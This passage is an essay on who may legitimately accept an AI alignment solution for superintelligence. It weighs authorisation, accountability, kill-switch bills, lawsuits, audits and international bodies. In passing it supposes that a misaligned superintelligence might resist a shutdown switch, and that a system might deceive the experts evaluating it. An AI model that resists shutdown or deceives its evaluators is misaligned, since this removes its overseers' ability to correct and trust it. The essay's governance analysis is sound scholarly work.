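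People must also be able to find out who holds authority and how they use it. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by cannot check the claim to authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give these residents authority.

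### Five conditions

These arguments suggest five conditions for a right to accept an alignment solution on behalf of others. The theories come from Lazar and from Rost, whose own subject is whether a superintelligent AI could ever legitimately govern people.

| Condition | What it requires | Theory that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The people at risk, or their representatives, have granted a limited power and can take it back | Lazar's democratic account of authority |
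| Published reasons | A reasonably competent outsider can check how the decider reached the decision | John Rawls's idea that citizens must be able to follow the reasons for using power over them |
| Outside checks | Somebody independent can demand answers and impose penalties | Mark Bovens's account of accountability |
| Power to contest and reverse | People can challenge the decision and stop it or undo it | Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will |
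| A voice for those who bear each error | People endangered by a launch and people harmed by waiting both take part | Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise |

In Pettit's theory, a kind master who never gives his slave an order still dominates the slave, because he could give one at any time. A developer with good intentions would also dominate other people if nobody could stop it.

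Some unelected institutions, such as central banks and constitutional courts, have great power. Rost observes that none of them perfectly meets every requirement of this kind. Legislatures accept these institutions because legislatures can monitor them and take back their powers. This arrangement fails if the overseers cannot understand what they oversee. Rost finds that normally independent checks would then weaken together, since they all depend on the ability to see what is going on. If nobody could evaluate an AI system, published reasons would be guesswork, and auditors and courts would have little else to examine.

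Being able to reverse the decision is the hardest condition to satisfy. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, a July 2026 announcement from Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Such a switch would be valuable for systems that cannot resist it, but it might not work on a misaligned superintelligence, so people would need the power to prevent its launch.

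### Who counts as affected

The fifth condition rests on what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. But whom it affects depends on what the voters choose, so nobody can tell who should have voted until the vote is over. Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the vote should include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone on Earth. That is an accurate description of who is affected by superintelligence, though it sounds absurd for a town's new swimming pool. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk.

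They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. The all-affected principle also gives her, or someone acting for her, a share in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues come close to this principle when they note that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. A company that decides for everybody takes away some of the control that people value most.

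Under a narrower principle, only people who must obey a decision get a say in it. This suits taxes and traffic laws, and it would mean that only Americans decide what American companies may build. But a 1% risk of death is a heavier burden than most laws impose, and people abroad would bear it without the protection of the American courts.

It is also hard to decide how much say each person should have. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to what each person has at stake. This would help patients, whom healthy voters could otherwise outvote every time. But measuring the stakes requires first deciding how to compare a patient's last chance of a cure with the 70 years a child might lose, and that comparison is much of what the vote is about.

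Random selection avoids the weighting problem but gives small groups little say. A thousand people drawn by lot from the whole world would include about 42 Americans, 173 Chinese and 178 Indians. At current death rates, only about eight of the thousand would die within a year, so the people with the least time to wait would have almost no influence. They would need their own representatives, like the patient representatives American drug regulators added to advisory committees in the 1990s under pressure from AIDS activists. Future people would need representatives too. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, though the commissioner mostly advises public bodies and cannot veto their plans.

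### Four candidates

The table compares four possible deciders. The percentages assume that the national regulator is American, since most of the leading developers are.

| Condition | Company alone | Company under outside review | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Only a general freedom to do business | The same, unless a law sets up the review | One country's voters | Governments, some of them unelected |
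| Published reasons | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Better, if the reviewer may publish freely | Usual, except on security matters | Depends on the treaty |
| Outside checks | Mostly lawsuits | Weak if the company picks the reviewer | Courts and the legislature | Mostly the member states |
| Contest and reverse | Customers and staff can leave | The reviewer can object but usually not block | Appeals and elections | Open to governments more than individuals |
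| Voice for those who bear premature acceptance | None | Indirect, through safety experts | About 4% of the world's people | Potentially everyone |
| Voice for those who bear belated acceptance | Only as customers | Rare | About 5% of the people who die each year | Potentially everyone |

### A company acting alone

In September 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres accused AI companies of tyranny in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. According to Torres, the companies' leaders say that their technology might kill everyone, yet they have never asked the public for permission to build it, and they promise that democracy will flourish once it exists. Torres also notes that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never set one up. Torres expects that the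 authorities would rush to arrest the managers of a fertiliser company in Toronto if it announced that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America.

Parts of Torres's case are weak. Torres infers from the unpopularity of chatbots that voters would end the whole enterprise, but polls show that most Americans prefer safety standards to a halt. Torres also attributes the leaders' conduct to a wish to become digital beings, which is hard to verify, and the charge of tyranny does not depend on it. Even if a majority would have said yes, a company that never asked has no authorisation. "Tyranny" fits best in Pettit's sense, where the complaint is that the companies could endanger everyone at will, even if they mean well.

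Developers have a serious defence. They operate under the laws of a democracy, and an elected legislature can stop them whenever it wants. Altman has said "we have to work within the democratic process", even if it is messy and slow. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California who does not favour self-regulation, writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the largest companies are "clamoring for regulation". Free societies also do not usually make inventors ask permission first, and if they had, they might have gone without many useful inventions that the public distrusted at the time. Amodei also argues that if democracies do not build powerful AI, autocracies will.

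This defence shows that the companies are not acting outside the law, and that American voters share responsibility for what they do. It works well for inventions whose harms a society can correct later, because a legislature that has not acted can still do so when problems appear. Its silence is much weaker permission when the first serious problem could leave no chance to correct it. American law also cannot authorise anything on behalf of the girl in Azerbaijan. The point about autocracies concerns the purpose of building AI, which is only one of Lazar's tests. He allows a good enough purpose to override the others, but only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. Restricting exports of advanced chips might be such a means.

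Outsiders can also go to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. A court hears both sides, publishes its reasons and allows appeals, so it meets several of the conditions better than a company does. But it would decide whether the companies broke Californian business law, not whether an alignment solution is good enough. Neither side has the job of speaking for patients abroad, who could lose a great deal if the plaintiffs won.

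### A company under outside review

A reviewer can correct a company's account of its own safety, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, although Anthropic had the right to veto that review. Schiff wants "truly independent monitors" inside every company. The White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

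Auditors have a reason to please the developers who hire them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage investments paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top marks to investments that later collapsed. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a common fund.

Reviewers also depend on what a company's staff are free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and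 accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which could help criminals or hostile states. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty, and the conversations were with an organisation that evaluates its models. A legally protected channel between staff and reviewers would let someone other than the company decide whether a disclosure was a leak or a warning.

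Even an excellent reviewer may have no power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which the US government's testing centre, CAISI, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so a staff shortage at CAISI puts everyone exposed to the model at risk. If the release had to wait for the evaluation, the same shortage would instead harm the people who needed the model.

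### A national regulator

The US government already decides some AI releases informally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the Trump administration gave what Axios called the green light. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalising government approval. This is better than a company deciding alone, because an elected government took part. But officials and the company decided in private, and the public could not check their reasons. Lazar's secret litter constables have the same fault.

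State governments have acted more openly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world, though Californians make up only about 0.5% of the world's population.

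Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none is law.

| Proposal | What the government could block | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model released without approval | Independent verification organisations |
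| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models that fail to meet acceptable safety, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so companies could no longer use untested models in-house. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Only one Republican has backed the bill so far. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

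When the FRONTIER Act was launched in July, a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". The Act has since changed, and all three current proposals leave stronger state laws in force. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. About 50 people die of all causes every 25 seconds, but the definition counts only harm that a model helps to cause, not deaths that a withheld model could have prevented.

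Some lawmakers would rule out acceptance altogether. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would remain in force even if researchers found an alignment solution that clearly worked. Congress could repeal it, but patients who might be helped by superintelligence would first have to win that repeal.

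An American regulator would answer to voters who bear a small part of either error, and who would gain more than most from a successful launch. Suppose premature acceptance would do 100 units of harm worldwide and belated acceptance 10. Counting everyone, a solution should have at least a 91% chance of working. If the United States would suffer 4% of the harm from a failed launch but receive 25% of the benefits of a successful one, roughly its share of the world economy, the same formula gives

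4 / (4 + 2.5) ≈ 62%.

A group of poor countries with 8% of the world's people and 1% of the benefits should insist on 99% confidence that a solution works before accepting it. A regulator that served its own citizens faithfully could therefore accept a solution far too early for everyone else. Officials also have a reason to wait too long, because they get more blame for visible disasters than for deaths during a delay. But there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

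### An international body

The principle of subsidiarity holds that decisions should be made at the lowest level that can handle them effectively. A national regulator can handle a hospital's diagnostic tool, but no nation can contain the effects of a failed superintelligence, so the principle points to an international body for the decision to accept an alignment solution for superintelligence. In September 2026, the heads of some technology companies urged the United Nations to act, according to Barrett's headline.

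The talks between the United States and China are the closest thing to joint decision-making so far. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement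 after the talks.

A firm agreement between these two governments could make everyone safer, because it would cover most of the leading developers, but the governments don't represent most of the people it would affect. Their countries have about 21% of the world's population and 22% of its deaths, and China's citizens cannot vote their government out.

A body with every country as a member would do better, but giving each country one vote would not represent people equally. In the UN General Assembly, the 129 smallest members could form a two-thirds majority with about 8% of the world's population. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total. Neither system ensures that a government represents its sick or its poor, and a minister from a poor country may care more about a promised data centre than about either group.

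International bodies can also be slow. The World Health Organization answers to nearly every government, including those of the countries where malaria kills the most children, yet it took six years after promising trial results to recommend the RTS,S vaccine. An international body for AI would therefore need a way for patients' representatives to demand a fresh decision when new evidence appears. It would also need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on the developers' word.

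### Doubts about democratic approval

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that democracy may not be the best system for avoiding human extinction. They start from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also want every earlier generation to have followed principles that kept humanity alive.

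Porter and Gibbons argue that voters have little incentive to become well informed or think rationally about politics, since a single vote rarely changes anything. Politicians who want to win the next election also prefer quick, visible benefits to protection against distant dangers. Porter and Gibbons would allow experiments with other systems, some of them undemocratic, instead of making democracy a requirement of justice.

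They accept that today's democracies arguably perform better than today's alternatives, but think some untried system might do better. They do not say which system would minimise the risk, and they do not rule out democracy. They also leave aside other arguments for equal rights, such as their importance for self-respect.

The argument also applies less well to AI than to asteroids. Porter and Gibbons have in mind dangers that are mostly remote, improbable and hard to understand. Alignment is hard to understand, but the people most worried about it expect trouble within years and think it far more likely than an asteroid impact. American voters have been more cautious than the companies. Their ignorance may do more harm by making them too cautious, if they keep refusing a solution after the evidence for it has become strong but remains too technical for them to follow. None of this favours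 leaving the decision to developers, whose investors and debts also push them to think short-term.

Voters' lack of expertise is a good reason not to hold a referendum on each model. It is a weaker objection to democratic approval, because voters can elect representatives who appoint experts, set the risk limit the experts must apply and dismiss them if they fail. Schiff calls himself "far from an expert", but so are most legislators who write laws on medicines and aircraft. Lazar asks only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to tell whether officials are using their power properly. A published safety case with independent reviews can realistically meet that standard. It cannot if even the experts are unable to tell whether a system is deceiving them, but then nobody has good grounds for accepting the solution.

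Emergencies are a harder case because there might be no time for consultation, for example if a reckless developer were about to launch or a new plague were killing millions. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be desirable for someone to be able to take drastic action when the world would otherwise fail to coordinate and face catastrophe. Lazar's framework also permits such action, as long as nothing less objectionable would work.

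Using emergency powers to stop a launch is much easier to justify than using them to launch, because a halt is easier to undo. But the philosopher Giorgio Agamben warns that such powers tend to become normal and to expand. If officials renewed a halt every month without new evidence, they could keep a working solution from patients for years. A time limit that only legislators could extend would guard against this.

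### A duty to regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They start with the precautionary principle, developed by environmental lawyers, which holds that uncertainty about how likely a harm is does not excuse postponing prevention when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law, and they combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI development before anyone has proved the danger.

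Each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precise content of the precautionary principle. Governments also disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to people outside their territory, where nearly everyone endangered by an American or Chinese launch lives. And a duty to regulate doesn't determine what the rules should be, so a state could arguably comply by requiring strong evidence of alignment, without banning anything.

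If the argument succeeds, it gives every government a reason to restrain developers on its own soil, but not the right to accept a solution on behalf of people elsewhere. A state needs less authority from foreigners to stop a launch within its borders than to permit one, because the launch would endanger them. But foreign patients would still have grounds to object if the state blocked a treatment that researchers had shown to be safe.

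Those patients can appeal to human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress. Nearly every country has ratified both, but China has not ratified the first and the United States has not ratified the second.
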